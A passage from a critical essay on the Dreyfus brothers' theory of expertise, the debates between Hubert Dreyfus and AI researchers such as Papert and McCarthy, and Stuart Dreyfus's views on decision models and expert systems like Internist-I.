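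The most important evidence came from Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master whose study of chess thinking first appeared in 1946. He asked players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move in a position they had not seen before. Grandmasters searched in much the same way as weaker players, although he had expected them to consider more moves and look further ahead. But within seconds they saw what mattered in the position, and often the right move. They could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after looking at it for a few seconds. De Groot attributed this to "intuitive experience", a kind of know-how that players cannot put into words.

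This is very close to the brothers' description of an expert, but Herbert Simon could also explain it. He thought that strong players had memorised a huge number of small patterns of pieces, and that recognising one brings to mind a move worth considering. Gobet and Chassy point out in *Expertise and Intuition* that Simon and Hubert Dreyfus agreed that expert intuition is fast, depends on perception and takes a great deal of practice. But each of Simon's pairs of pattern and move is a rule that a computer could apply. The brothers objected that any position contains several patterns, which would suggest several moves, and that Simon had not explained how the player settles on one. They thought players took in the position as a whole. De Groot's results do not settle this, since both sides expect a grandmaster to see the right move quickly.

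The brothers ran an experiment to show how little a strong player needs to calculate. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. Stuart reports that Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games and still played fluently, although the sums kept his analytical mind fully occupied.

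Stuart's account leaves out the number of games, the scores and how many sums Kaplan got right. Its worst omission is that it includes no games between the same two players without the adding. Kaplan was the stronger player, so we would expect him to win more than half the time. If he normally won eight games in ten and won six while adding, the adding would have hurt his play a lot, but he would still have more than held his own. Gobet and Chassy also note that nobody knows how much the unusual conditions affected his opponent.

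Better experiments contradict the brothers, at least in part. According to Gobet and Chassy, Robbins and colleagues (1995) tested large samples of players under controlled conditions and found that a demanding second task made them choose substantially worse moves. The brothers could reply that Robbins used tactical positions, which require players to calculate exact sequences of moves, whereas Kaplan may have relied on a general feel for the position. Gobet and Chassy doubt this, because almost every game between masters reaches a point where tactics decide it.

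Results from fast chess fit the brothers' account better. Gobet and Chassy cite a study by Burns (2004), in which performance at about five seconds a move shared 81% of its variance with ratings from normal games, where players have about three minutes a move. Most of what makes some players better than others must therefore take effect within five seconds. But the study compares players with one another, so its result could hold even if everyone played worse when rushed. Other studies have found that players do get worse with less time, although grandmasters remain strong.

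### Do experts search?

Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who had worked with Simon on chess memory, sharpened his criticism in a later article, *The Future of Expertise* (2018). He wrote that the brothers believed experts acted purely by intuition, without search or analysis, and that they had ignored the contrary evidence that de Groot began collecting. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (2018), Stuart Dreyfus and B. Scot Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, called this "a complete caricature". They replied that the brothers had written that experts do not solve problems "when things are proceeding normally", and that Gobet had overlooked this qualification, their pages on deliberative rationality, and a 1982 paper in which Stuart discussed de Groot with approval.

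In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet considered normal and abnormal situations separately. At least one of de Groot's positions was quite ordinary, and several players remarked that it resembled positions they knew, yet every transcript from the experiment shows the player searching. On abnormal situations, Gobet found that *Mind over Machine* contradicted itself. In one passage an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving", while in another a chess master works through sequences of moves, and the brothers never explain when experts do one or the other. Gobet also asked why the brothers had left de Groot out of the book if Stuart already knew de Groot's work.

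Dreyfus and Rousse were right that Gobet had overstated the brothers' view. In the 1981 version of the paper they mention, Stuart says that a good move generally presents itself to the chess expert, and immediately adds that calculations follow. But Gobet's reply does point to a gap in the model. If experts calculate whenever they need to, the model has to specify how often they do so and how much it contributes. The brothers did claim that the quality of a move depends "surprisingly little" on anything beyond intuition, and Stuart's reason was that masters play almost as well at ten seconds a move. The experiments on interference and thinking time suggest that calculation matters more than that. Gobet gives De Groot's transcripts too much weight on this point, though, since asking people to think aloud about a new position may encourage them to search.

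Stuart also warned against generalising from chess. A player can look ahead because an imagined position is as complete and meaningful as the one on the board. That isn't true of the future a business manager has to imagine, so Gobet could be right about chess masters and wrong about managers. But the brothers have the same problem, because most of their experimental evidence about experts comes from chess.

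In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus distinguish the "perspectival deliberation" of experts and masters from the calculative deliberation of the lower stages. They also argue that experts can change their view of a situation without deliberating, much as a viewer can suddenly see an ambiguous drawing differently.

### Do people really go through the stages?

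The model has had its greatest influence in nursing. Patricia Benner adopted the five stages in *From Novice to Expert* (1984) and based her work on group interviews, detailed observation and nurses' accounts of their own careers. Rousse and Dreyfus take one of their examples of expertise from her later research. A nurse who knows a patient well can tell from his colour, his eyes or a tremor that his heart is about to stop, before the monitors show any clear change, and she adjusts his drugs and ventilator to prevent it.

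Benner also gave the brothers their main evidence about emotion. She found that nurses who let themselves feel satisfaction at good work and remorse over mistakes became experts. Nurses who kept their distance did not advance beyond competence, and eventually burned out trying to keep track of the rules. This fits the model well, but it does not show that involvement causes expertise. Nurses who are already good at the job may find it easier to stay involved, and exhaustion may make nurses detached.

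The stages are harder to confirm. In *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, Gobet and Chassy accept that nurses have real intuitions and that the model roughly captures how their work changes from slow and hesitant to fast and fluent. But they object that Benner's largest study assigned nurses to stages by years of experience and supervisors' opinions, neither of which reliably indicates skill. They also note that researchers had done very few experiments on nursing expertise, whereas they had tested doctors' perception, memory and decisions for years.

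They also doubt the brothers' account of the direction of learning. Experts in physics look for the abstract principle behind a problem, while novices are distracted by its concrete details, the reverse of what the brothers describe. Several of the skills on Benner's own list, such as explaining to a patient the reasons for a procedure, require knowledge that the nurse can put into words. The brothers could reply that explaining a procedure is a different skill from noticing that a patient is in danger, but then expert nursing involves a good deal more than intuition.

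The same person may also be fluent in one part of a job and hesitant in another, as Benner often remarked. Rousse and Dreyfus now say that a person's stage is not fixed, and that an experienced person may drop to a lower one when something is new. This is more plausible than saying that everyone moves up one stage at a time, but it makes the model harder to test. If an experienced nurse stops to reason something out, a defender can always say that she is only competent for the moment. To rule out that reply, a researcher would have to identify the best nurses by an independent measure, such as how their patients fare, before finding out how much they reason. Benner did refer to patients' outcomes, but she relied mainly on what nurses said about their work.

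## What did AI researchers reply to Dreyfus?

AI researchers began answering Hubert Dreyfus soon after his 1965 report for RAND, long before he and his brother developed their account of expertise. Some said that he misunderstood the programs he wrote about, and others that he was wrong to conclude from slow early progress that the field would fail. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, hoped that a better logic would supply the common sense that programs lacked. The sociologist Harry Collins accepted much of the critique but thought Dreyfus was wrong about where the boundary between people and machines lies.

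### Did Dreyfus understand the programs?

Seymour Papert worked on AI at MIT, where Dreyfus was then teaching philosophy. In January 1968 Papert replied to him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long draft memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He thought Dreyfus's conclusions were banal because any taxi driver would agree with them, and asked only whether Dreyfus had better reasons for them than a taxi driver would. He decided that Dreyfus knew too little about programming to tell a temporary difficulty from a permanent one.

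Dreyfus had noted that a mechanical hand at MIT, which a computer guided with an electronic eye, took minutes to pick up a block, and he doubted that such a machine would be fast enough for ping-pong. Papert replied that the experimenters had chosen a slow eye because it was easier to program, and that they had cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's article was in press. He added that he had started the talk of ping-pong himself, as a joke. Papert was clearly right on this point, because the speed of one laboratory's equipment is very weak evidence of what computers can do.

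Papert also defended Herbert Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of hiding his difficulties with chess. Dreyfus had written that a 1962 article by Simon gave the impression that a champion program was almost ready. According to Papert, the article was about people following a set of rules for finding checkmates. Four months later, Simon and his colleagues published a frank account of how badly their chess program played, and Dreyfus himself quoted it a few pages after his accusation.

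Another mistake concerned checkers and chess, which Dreyfus had put in different areas of his map of intelligent activities. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert calculated that if a player has five possible moves at each turn, the next twenty moves can go 5²⁰ ways, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined one of them every microsecond would need three years to choose a move. Papert thought that seven possible moves was a better average for checkers, and thirty for chess. On those figures, looking twelve moves ahead in checkers takes about as much searching as looking seven moves ahead in chess. That advantage is useful, but it is only a difference of degree. Dreyfus had allowed that the boundary between the two areas need not be absolute, but he still used it to explain why programmers had succeeded at one game and failed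 at the other.

Papert also answered one of Dreyfus's better arguments, which was about circular definitions. Dreyfus had said that a programmer could not define "danger" in chess without mentioning danger again, and that a computer could not settle the meaning of any word in a sentence until it had settled all the others. Papert replied that nobody can find x from the equation x + y = 101 until they know y, or find y until they know x, but with a second equation, x − y = 99, both are easy to find. He added that programmers often define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of a number is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and the factorial of zero is one, so the calculation always reaches zero and stops.

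This removes the circle in chess, because a programmer can define danger by looking one move less far ahead each time and have the program count the pieces when it reaches its limit. Language is harder. Papert could solve his equations because they were already written down, but nobody had written down how the meaning of "near" depends on whether the speaker is in a crowd or on the moon. So Dreyfus was wrong to blame the circle, but the missing equations were a serious obstacle. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious problem for programmers, and denied only that Dreyfus had explained why.

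Papert was less successful on the problem of finding relevant facts. Dreyfus had argued that every added fact gives a program more to search through. Papert objected that Dreyfus imagined a computer reading its lists from top to bottom, as though people had to read the whole telephone directory to find a number. Alphabetical order makes that unnecessary, and programmers had cleverer methods too. But alphabetical order helps only people who already have the name. Papert himself observed that someone who has only the number must read half the book on average to find whose it is. A bettor at the races has a similar problem, because he wants any fact that might affect the race, and facts such as a horse's allergy are not indexed that way. A program could look for similar past races instead, but Papert conceded that almost nothing was known about how quickly a computer could find the closest match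 in a large list.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus relied on very early programs and ignored newer work such as Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT. Papert thought STUDENT showed that a program could use a vague expectation about a whole text to interpret its parts, because it assumed that any story described an algebraic relationship. Dreyfus discussed STUDENT in his 1972 book, and one of the program's mistakes is a fair answer to Papert. It read "times" in "the number of times I went to the movies" as multiplication. STUDENT did have an expectation about the whole text, but Bobrow had fixed it in advance, and the program had no way to detect when it led to nonsense.

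### The game against MacHack

In 1967, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Richard Greenblatt's program MacHack, and Dreyfus lost. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, reprinted the game and added only a phrase from his 1965 report: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

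Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice beat one particular chess program in 1960, but others have remembered him as claiming much more. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack* quotes an oral history in which Greenblatt recalls Dreyfus saying that computers would never be any good at chess and adds that Dreyfus thought himself a better player than he was. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, says he claimed that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. However, *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur in his book.

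Dreyfus was right that the sentence in SIGART was about existing programs, but he had made a prediction elsewhere in the same report. He wrote that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion, and he put chess in one of the two areas where significant developments would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", but MacHack ran on an ordinary digital computer.

Papert thought MacHack left Dreyfus with an awkward choice. If he dismissed the program as insignificant because it was nowhere near world champion, then the limit he had announced lay beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers who hoped only to match ordinary people had no reason to worry about it. If he admitted that it was significant, his method of finding the limit had failed in the case he had studied most closely. Papert's argument seems right. He also suspected that the earlier programs had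 played so badly because they were full of programming errors, which nobody had found in the few games they had played.

Dreyfus's loss to MacHack has less bearing on his description of human players. The program won by examining thousands of positions, which Dreyfus had never denied a machine could do, and one game against a weak player does not show how strong players find their moves.

### Is slow progress evidence of failure?

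Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, dismissed Dreyfus's arguments as "garbage", according to *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), a profile of Dreyfus in Science 85. Robert Wilensky, who ran the AI laboratory at Berkeley, was more polite. He told the magazine that some things were harder to formalise than others, and that the interesting questions were where to draw the line and whether researchers could keep pushing it further. He mainly objected to saying so early that they would fail. Dreyfus thought it more reasonable to ask why anyone assumed they would succeed.

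Papert also discounted early failures because the programs Dreyfus discussed had each taken less work than a new programming language. Papert believed that intelligence depended on a great deal of knowledge, so he expected little from a program that one person could write. He thought Dreyfus should have expected even less, since Dreyfus believed that making a program intelligent was infinitely difficult.

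The philosopher Bernard Williams was also impatient with talk of the old failures. In his 1973 review for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that it was not very interesting to hear again about the ten-year-old. He was more concerned that Dreyfus's philosophical arguments might not explain anything. Dreyfus had said that people solve problems by telling the essential from the inessential, and that machines cannot do this. Williams replied that solving a complex problem already consists in telling them apart, so Dreyfus had said that machines can't solve the problem without giving a reason. Dreyfus also described the experience of a problem suddenly organising itself around one promising approach. Williams thought a machine might well be incapable of such an experience, but saw little reason to think it needed one.

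Dreyfus answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in June 1974. He said that he had explicitly denied offering a proof of impossibility, and Williams apologised for not having made this clear. Dreyfus claimed to have found that programs succeeded when only a few clearly specified facts could be relevant, and failed when almost anything could be. In checkers, the colour and position of the pieces matter, but never their size or temperature. By contrast, a translator who reads "The book is in the pen" has to know how big books and pens are to realise that the pen is probably a playpen. The context matters too, because in a James Bond film the book might be in a fountain pen.

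Dreyfus supported this with two recent projects from MIT. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could answer questions about a simulated world of coloured blocks and move the blocks on request. Williams had cited work of this kind as progress in handling context, but Dreyfus replied that the program did well because Winograd had removed the context. Eugene Charniak had tried to write a program that could understand a single episode in a children's story. The episode involved owning, giving and wanting things, and according to Dreyfus nobody had managed to program it.

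This argument is much better than the complaint about stagnation, because it can be used to predict which programs will fail. Dreyfus also used it to improve on the explanation given by Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who had surveyed AI for the British research council and found its larger goals as remote as ever. Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the multiplication of possibilities as a problem involves more variables. Dreyfus saw that researchers could always hope to find a cleverer way to cut down the possibilities. His own explanation left them no such hope, because a program cannot cut down a list of relevant facts that nobody can write.

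Williams had suggested that researchers might still reproduce a fragment of intelligence, perhaps by starting with simpler animals. Dreyfus answered that intelligence was "not a piecemeal affair", and that a program that knew all about blocks but nothing about wanting would not be intelligent at all. Williams complained that he had ignored the animals again. Dreyfus needed an answer on this point, because an argument from the unity of human culture does not apply to a rat, which finds its way around without any idea of property or gifts.

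Williams also thought that Dreyfus conceded too much by allowing that an artificial organism might be intelligent. If engineers could build one from scratch, they would understand how its structure produced its behaviour, and he saw no reason why they could not model that structure on a digital computer. The philosopher John Haugeland replied, in a letter printed beside Dreyfus's, that a brain might have no separate working parts. If its processes have no clear boundaries between them, it may have no structure a program could copy. Williams accepted that this was possible, but asked whether anybody could then understand a brain well enough to make one.

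By the 1990s, Dreyfus was arguing more carefully from AI's failures. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) accepted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, but called it a "degenerating research program", a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Such a programme starts with impressive results in a limited field and attracts followers as researchers extend it. Then it runs into important phenomena that its methods cannot handle, and researchers leave once a better alternative appears. Dreyfus saw a sign of this in two statements by Marvin Minsky, who had once announced that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, but told a reporter in 1982 that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

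Lakatos's idea gives researchers a sensible basis for deciding what to work on next. But Dreyfus went too far when he also wrote that there was no reason to think symbolic AI could ever succeed. Researchers sometimes return to a programme they have abandoned, and they had just returned to neural networks, the alternative he had in mind, after long neglect.

In the same introduction, Dreyfus described his work since 1965 as a "repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that symbolic AI would fail. Papert had made a similar accusation in 1968, writing that Dreyfus was wandering in search of arguments. The admission is less damaging than it sounds, since scientists also spend years trying to justify a hunch. But it suggests that refuting one of his arguments was unlikely to change his mind.

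Dreyfus told the magazine Science 85 that he would bet the matter would be settled within twenty years, and his hunch was that people would have given up by then. He was partly right. By 2005 few researchers expected to get general intelligence from hand-written rules, but many were trying to get it in other ways.

### Can better logic supply common sense?

It is hard to accuse John McCarthy of having expected quick results. In his 1958 proposal *Programs with Common Sense*, he observed that programs could already solve some problems that people find difficult, but could not yet do verbal reasoning that almost anyone can manage. He wanted to state everyday facts in a formal language and have a program draw the immediate conclusions. When the Dreyfus brothers circulated a critique of AI in 1986, McCarthy (1986) complained in *Reply to Dreyfus's* that their history of the field left this project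 out. He agreed that the problem of common sense was unsolved, but wrote that "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable" and that science takes a long time.

His example of progress was non-monotonic reasoning, which researchers had formalised only in the late 1970s. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If a set of facts implies that a horse will run well, the facts still imply it when somebody adds that the horse is ill. A non-monotonic program can conclude that the horse will run well if it has no information to the contrary, and withdraw that conclusion when somebody adds the illness.

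This answers part of Dreyfus's argument about the races. He had said that a machine must either check every possible exception, which would take for ever, or leave some out. A non-monotonic program does neither, because it assumes that things are normal until it receives information to the contrary. But when it receives the information that there is goldenrod beside the track, it still has to identify this as a reason to revise its conclusion. Somebody must have given it rules connecting goldenrod, allergies and racing to make that possible, and the regress argument is about whether such rules ever come to an end. McCarthy acknowledged that non-monotonic inference might not be enough.

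McCarthy criticized the brothers' own proposals more sharply. They suggested that the behavior of solids and liquids might have no theory simpler than a list of typical cases, which children build up over years of play. McCarthy asked how knowing what is "typical" differed from having a general theory. The brothers admitted that such a list was useless without an ability to see which case a new situation resembled, and McCarthy objected that they had not described this ability. They had hinted that the brain might compare whole situations as if they were holograms, without breaking them into features. McCarthy replied that people can also see which part of one thing corresponds to which part of another. Dreyfus later gave up the hologram idea, which he called "somewhat vague and implausible" in *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

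In a second reply a month later, McCarthy welcomed the brothers to theoretical AI because they were now proposing mechanisms. He admitted that he had not had time to read the book they referred to. As he understood it, they explained skill as a set of learned responses to situations. He objected that people also combine facts they have learned separately. Sherlock Holmes knows that a dog did not bark on the night a horse disappeared, and that the horse's trainer was the dog's master. From these facts he can infer that the trainer took the horse, even if he has never seen a similar case.

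The brothers could say that they expected this kind of step-by-step thinking in unfamiliar situations. But Holmes is no beginner, so reasoning from stated facts must be more than a fallback for when an expert's skill runs out. Dreyfus has a better reply, which is that Holmes needed judgement to notice that the dog's silence mattered. Countless other things also failed to happen that night, and nobody else had thought the silence worth mentioning. A logic program can draw the conclusion once somebody has written down that the dog did not bark, but McCarthy's reply does not explain how a program would notice that this fact mattered.

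McCarthy (1990) still argued, in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, that philosophy could contribute to AI by treating some of its traditional subjects in more detail. Dreyfus's objection was that there would always be more detail to add.

### Is the line in the wrong place?

The journal Artificial Intelligence published five reviews of Dreyfus's 1992 book, together with his response, as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1996). McCarthy wrote one of the reviews, and Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies how scientists acquire and pass on their skills, wrote another. In *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), Collins accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three faults in the theory behind them.

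He charged Dreyfus with exempting science, technology and mathematics from the analysis he applied to the rest of culture. Dreyfus had held that rules are enough for logic and arithmetic but not for ordinary life. But his argument that rules need interpretation came largely from Wittgenstein, whose own examples included arithmetic. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to keep adding two but, after reaching 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that this is what the teacher meant. If even adding two depends on a shared sense of how to go on, Dreyfus cannot explain computers' success at arithmetic by saying that arithmetic needs no such sense.

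Collins also thought that Dreyfus overlooked how much of what a computer seems to do is done by its user. For example, a physician using MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had to describe a patient by answering the program's questions, and then decide what to make of its advice. So people may be able to use a machine for a task it could never do alone, if they can make up for what it lacks. Collins wanted researchers to spend less time on what computers cannot do and more on why they succeed when they do.

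Dreyfus could reply that his claim was about the machine alone, and that Collins had only shown how much help it needs. That is a good defence, but it makes the evidence on both sides harder to interpret, because a program's record depends partly on who is using it.

Collins's remaining objection was that Dreyfus attributed to every individual what was true only of the group. Human language might be quite different if people did not have bodies that walk, eat and sit down, but it does not follow that every speaker needs such a body. Someone paralysed from birth can learn to talk about dancing by living among people who dance. If so, a computer might not need a human body either, as long as it could become a member of a society, and Collins wanted researchers to find out whether a machine could do that. Dreyfus could point out that a paralysed person still gets hungry, feels pain and cares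 what happens next, and that these may matter more than being able to dance.

### Critics who wrote programs

Some people in computing came to agree with much of what Dreyfus said. The best known was Winograd, whose blocks program Dreyfus had used as an example of a world without context. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores, a former finance minister of Chile, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which drew on Heidegger as Dreyfus had. They argued that a program can deal only with the objects and properties that its designer has picked out. They concluded that designers should stop trying to make computers understand people and instead build tools that help people deal with one another. One such tool was the Coordinator, a program for office messages that asked users to mark each message as a request, a promise and so on. Nobody had to claim that the computer understood the messages,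 but users still had to fit their dealings with colleagues into categories that a designer had chosen.

Philip Agre tried to change AI from within. As a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, he began studying planning and spent a couple of years writing down small episodes from his own life, such as the cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed up. As he recorded more of them, the standard theory of planning seemed to fit less well. He sought out Dreyfus, who got him reading Heidegger, and he came to believe that AI should start from routine activity in familiar surroundings rather than from problem-solving in the head.

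Agre's colleagues told him to prove his objection by writing better programs. He found that they had trouble even understanding it, because they used "planning" both for a particular kind of algorithm and for anything that gives behaviour an order. Denying that people plan therefore seemed to them like denying that people's behaviour has any coherent cause. The same confusion may lie behind an earlier exchange. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, told Science 85 that "one way or another, humans have algorithms", and called Dreyfus a mystic for thinking that nobody could find them. Dreyfus had no need to deny that people have algorithms if the word means whatever orderly process goes on in the brain, but if it means a set of rules that a programmer could write down, Schank was assuming what was in dispute.

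Agre and his fellow student David Chapman did produce a program, Pengi, which was mostly Chapman's work. It controlled a penguin in a video game and chose its actions from moment to moment instead of making a plan and carrying it out. It played reasonably well, but Agre later decided that it was not the clear alternative they had hoped for. Pengi had an overhead view of the whole game and no body, so it had no real sense of being in one place. Anything on the screen might matter at any time, and the program had constant difficulty keeping track of the most important things.

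Dreyfus could have taken this as more evidence that a machine without a body cannot tell what is relevant. Agre, however, thought that a critic who believes a program rests on a mistake should predict what trouble the mistake would cause and then check whether it appears. If it does, researchers can use what they learned to design the next program, and if it doesn't, the critic has to explain why.

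## What did the Dreyfus brothers think decision-support systems were for?

Stuart Dreyfus belonged to the profession that built formal models for managers, and he worried that it was losing their trust. In his 1981 report on business expertise, he repeated a complaint that managers felt unable to use their judgement in the face of "numbers, numbers, numbers". He argued that a model represents the way a beginner understands a situation. Most of his colleagues thought it was a simplified version of what an experienced manager knows, and that computing power would more than make up for the simplification. If Stuart was right, adding detail to a model would not bring it closer to an expert's understanding, and modellers needed to work out where a beginner's understanding was good enough.

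### What a model leaves out

Stuart accepted systematic analysis for some problems. An oil company that wants the cheapest blend of petroleum within clear physical limits has an objective problem that suits a model. His concern was with unstructured problems, such as whether to expand a plant. He did not work through that example, but an invented case shows how a manager could use a model for it. Suppose a factory can make 10,000 units a month and has orders for 9,500. For $5 million, the manager could add a production line that makes another 2,000 a month.

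| Part of the model | What it contains | In the factory example |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Facts about the present that nobody can change at once | Current orders and capacity |
| Decision variables | Things the manager can change | Whether to build the line |
| Constraints | Limits on what is allowed | The most the company can borrow |
| Dynamic rules | Predictions of the future from the present and the decision | Orders grow by 5% a year |
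| Criterion | A score for each outcome | Five years' extra profit, less the cost of the line |

If orders grow by 5% a year, they pass the factory's capacity in the second year. Over five years, the new line lets the company sell about 60,000 more units. At a profit of $100 each, these bring in $6 million, so the manager should build it. But if orders grow by only 3%, the company sells about 26,000 more units and loses money on the line. The arithmetic is easy, but the decision depends almost entirely on a growth rate that somebody had to supply.

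Stuart thought that some expertise was lost at nearly every step, starting with the state variables. Henry Mintzberg, a management researcher who had observed executives at work, found that they preferred fresh news, even gossip and hearsay, to the many routine reports they received. The factory manager may have heard that her largest customer is unhappy before this shows in the order figures. To build the model, she has to list in advance everything that matters, although in practice the important things simply stand out to her. Stuart thought this reduced her from an expert to a proficient performer, one stage lower in the brothers' model of skill. If she also had to work out what would matter in three years' time, he thought she became merely competent. A modeller who includes everything to be safe gets the performance of an advanced beginner, and one who allows only objective facts gets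 that of a novice.

The manager can easily list her present options, but a model that looks several years ahead also needs her future ones, such as whether to extend the line in year three. Stuart compared asking her about these with asking a driver how he would react to a situation described only by speed, visibility and the state of the road. The driver would react almost automatically on a real road, but with only the description he has to reason it out, and he does it less well.

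Stuart worried least about the constraints and more about the dynamic rules, because an expert's predictions need not come from any rule. The manager may be sure that a rival will cut prices if she expands, without being able to say why. A modeller can invent a rule that fits the manager's past predictions, but Stuart called applying it to cases she has never considered "an act of faith". He added that experts learn to expect surprises and sometimes sensibly wait. This is hard to model, since nobody can list the responses to an event that nobody has thought of.

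Stuart Dreyfus believed that experienced people rarely add up weighted considerations before they decide. When asked for the weights afterwards, they choose ones that support the decision they have already made. For example, a manager who wants to launch a new product line can give market share enough weight to justify it.

Stuart discussed decision analysis separately. In this method, an analyst sets out a decision as a tree of choices and chance events, and asks the expert how likely each event is and how good each outcome would be. Stuart objected that experience does not teach people such probabilities. He had learned not to trust BART, his local train system, but could not have said what fraction of his trips had gone wrong. He also quoted Rex Brown, a consultant in decision analysis, who regarded choices later in the tree as a serious difficulty because the analyst assumes that people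 will still see the problem the same way when they reach them.

These are good reasons to be careful with models, but they do not show that the manager would decide better without one. Her feeling for the market may be better than any growth rate she could state, but she could still be wrong about whether the line will pay for itself. Stuart's way of grading models is also doubtful. A model that treats every fact the same way resembles an advanced beginner, but it may get better results than one because it isn't subject to slips or fatigue.

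### Who should use a model, and when?

Stuart recommended models for routine operations, such as replacing equipment and stocking spare parts, as well as for objective problems. He believed a talented expert could do even these routine jobs better than a formula, but the formula would do them well enough and free the expert for something more important. He also thought modellers could safely help inexperienced managers and companies whose advisers each understood only part of a problem.

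Models were also useful in situations so new that nobody had relevant experience. If the factory's owners were planning their first plant abroad, they could build one large model containing everything that seemed relevant and then drop whatever made little difference to the result. Or they could build several small models, each based on a different view of the situation, such as a price war or a shortage of skilled workers. The small models might well disagree, but Stuart thought they might still be as useful as the large one, whose single recommendation was comforting only to people who ignored how poor it was.

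Stuart was much stricter about experts in familiar situations, who he thought should never accept a model's conclusion against their own intuition. If deliberative rationality still left an expert torn between two options, he thought tossing a coin was as reliable as using a model, and cheaper. This is an exaggeration. If the factory manager likes two plans equally and calculates that one would bankrupt the company in a mild recession, she has learned something she could not learn by tossing a coin. Stuart himself allowed that models could clarify the objective facts of a problem.

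Stuart also answered two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, who wanted decisions that people could inspect. They had complained that governments that rely on wise advisers leave the public at the mercy of a mental process nobody understands. Stuart agreed that nobody understood it. But he wrote that, until science could explain expert judgement, the choice was "transparent and novice or mysterious and expert", and that proven experts should not feel obliged to explain themselves in formal terms.

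This depends on being able to tell who the proven experts are. A chess player has a rating, but a factory manager may decide on only three expansions in her career, and a long boom could make all of them look wise. Stuart admitted that it is never clear when a manager has enough experience to outperform a model. He left the manager to judge this by an "intuitive sense of self-assurance". This seems to me the weakest part of his scheme, because a manager who overestimates her experience is also the most likely to ignore the model.

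Stuart did concede that some managers might reconsider a fixed view if a model contradicted it. He gave this little weight, but it suggests a better rule than the one he offered experts. When a result is unwelcome, the factory manager can check her facts again and still make the decision herself.

### Do expert systems stop at competence?

The brothers claimed that expert systems never rival the experts whose rules they follow, and they used figures to support this. In *Mindless Machines*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) relied mainly on Internist-I, a University of Pittsburgh program that diagnosed diseases across internal medicine. In a trial on 19 patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses, the program missed 18, clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital missed 15, and what the brothers called a committee of medical experts missed 8.

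The figures match those in the original paper, Miller, Pople and Myers's *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982). The program had a profile of each of about 500 diseases, listing the findings that can occur with it. Physicians had given each finding one number for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often the disease produces it. The program added points for findings that a disease would explain, and subtracted points for findings that the disease should have produced but had not, and for findings that the disease did not explain. When one disease was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program settled on it. This is calculation, but Miller and colleagues stressed that the numbers recorded physicians' judgements, because medical journals rarely contained exact figures.

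The full results are more favourable to the program than the brothers' summary:

| | Internist-I | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, out of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed diagnoses | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Total errors | 29 | 28 | 21 |

The brothers left out the wrong diagnoses. With those included, the program did about as well as the hospital's clinicians, though still clearly worse than the best group. That group was the physicians who had discussed the cases at the hospital's published conferences, not a committee. They were also not the experts whose knowledge the program used, which came from medical literature and from clinicians including Jack Myers, who co-wrote the paper. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that the first versions were meant to imitate his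 own way of diagnosing, so people jokingly called the project "Jack in the box". A proper test of the brothers' claim would have had to compare the program with Myers.

The choice of cases also favoured the program. The trial's designers looked at 42 published cases and used only the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's files. In a hospital, the program would also have been used on patients like those excluded, whom it could not have diagnosed fully.

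Internist-I's mistakes also lend the brothers some support. The most common was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had a low level of potassium in the blood, which can help to bring on a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Internist-I diagnosed the brain disorder, treated the low potassium as one of its effects, and so did not search for a separate cause. It could not withdraw a diagnosis once it had made one. Miller and colleagues wrote that it worked with "tunnel vision", the same phrase the brothers used for experts stuck in a mistaken view. Miller's group thought a better description of causes would help, and planned a successor that would include one. The brothers would have expected the successor to run into further exceptions, but we cannot tell from the trial which side was right.

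Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1986), in *Why Computers May Never Think like People*, claimed that AI researchers would do whatever it took to protect the image of their science. That was unfair to the Pittsburgh group, who had published the figures the brothers used and had said plainly that their program was not reliable enough to use on patients.

The brothers' other example was Prospector, a program from the Stanford Research Institute that used geologists' rules to look for minerals. American television news had reported that it discovered molybdenum at Mount Tolman in Washington State. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the researchers had already told the program about the molybdenum field, and it only mapped the parts that nobody had drilled. Drilling showed that the map was basically right, but the metal was too deep to be worth mining. This is a fair correction of the news story, but it does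 not show that Prospector was worse than a geologist, because the brothers do not report what any geologist predicted.

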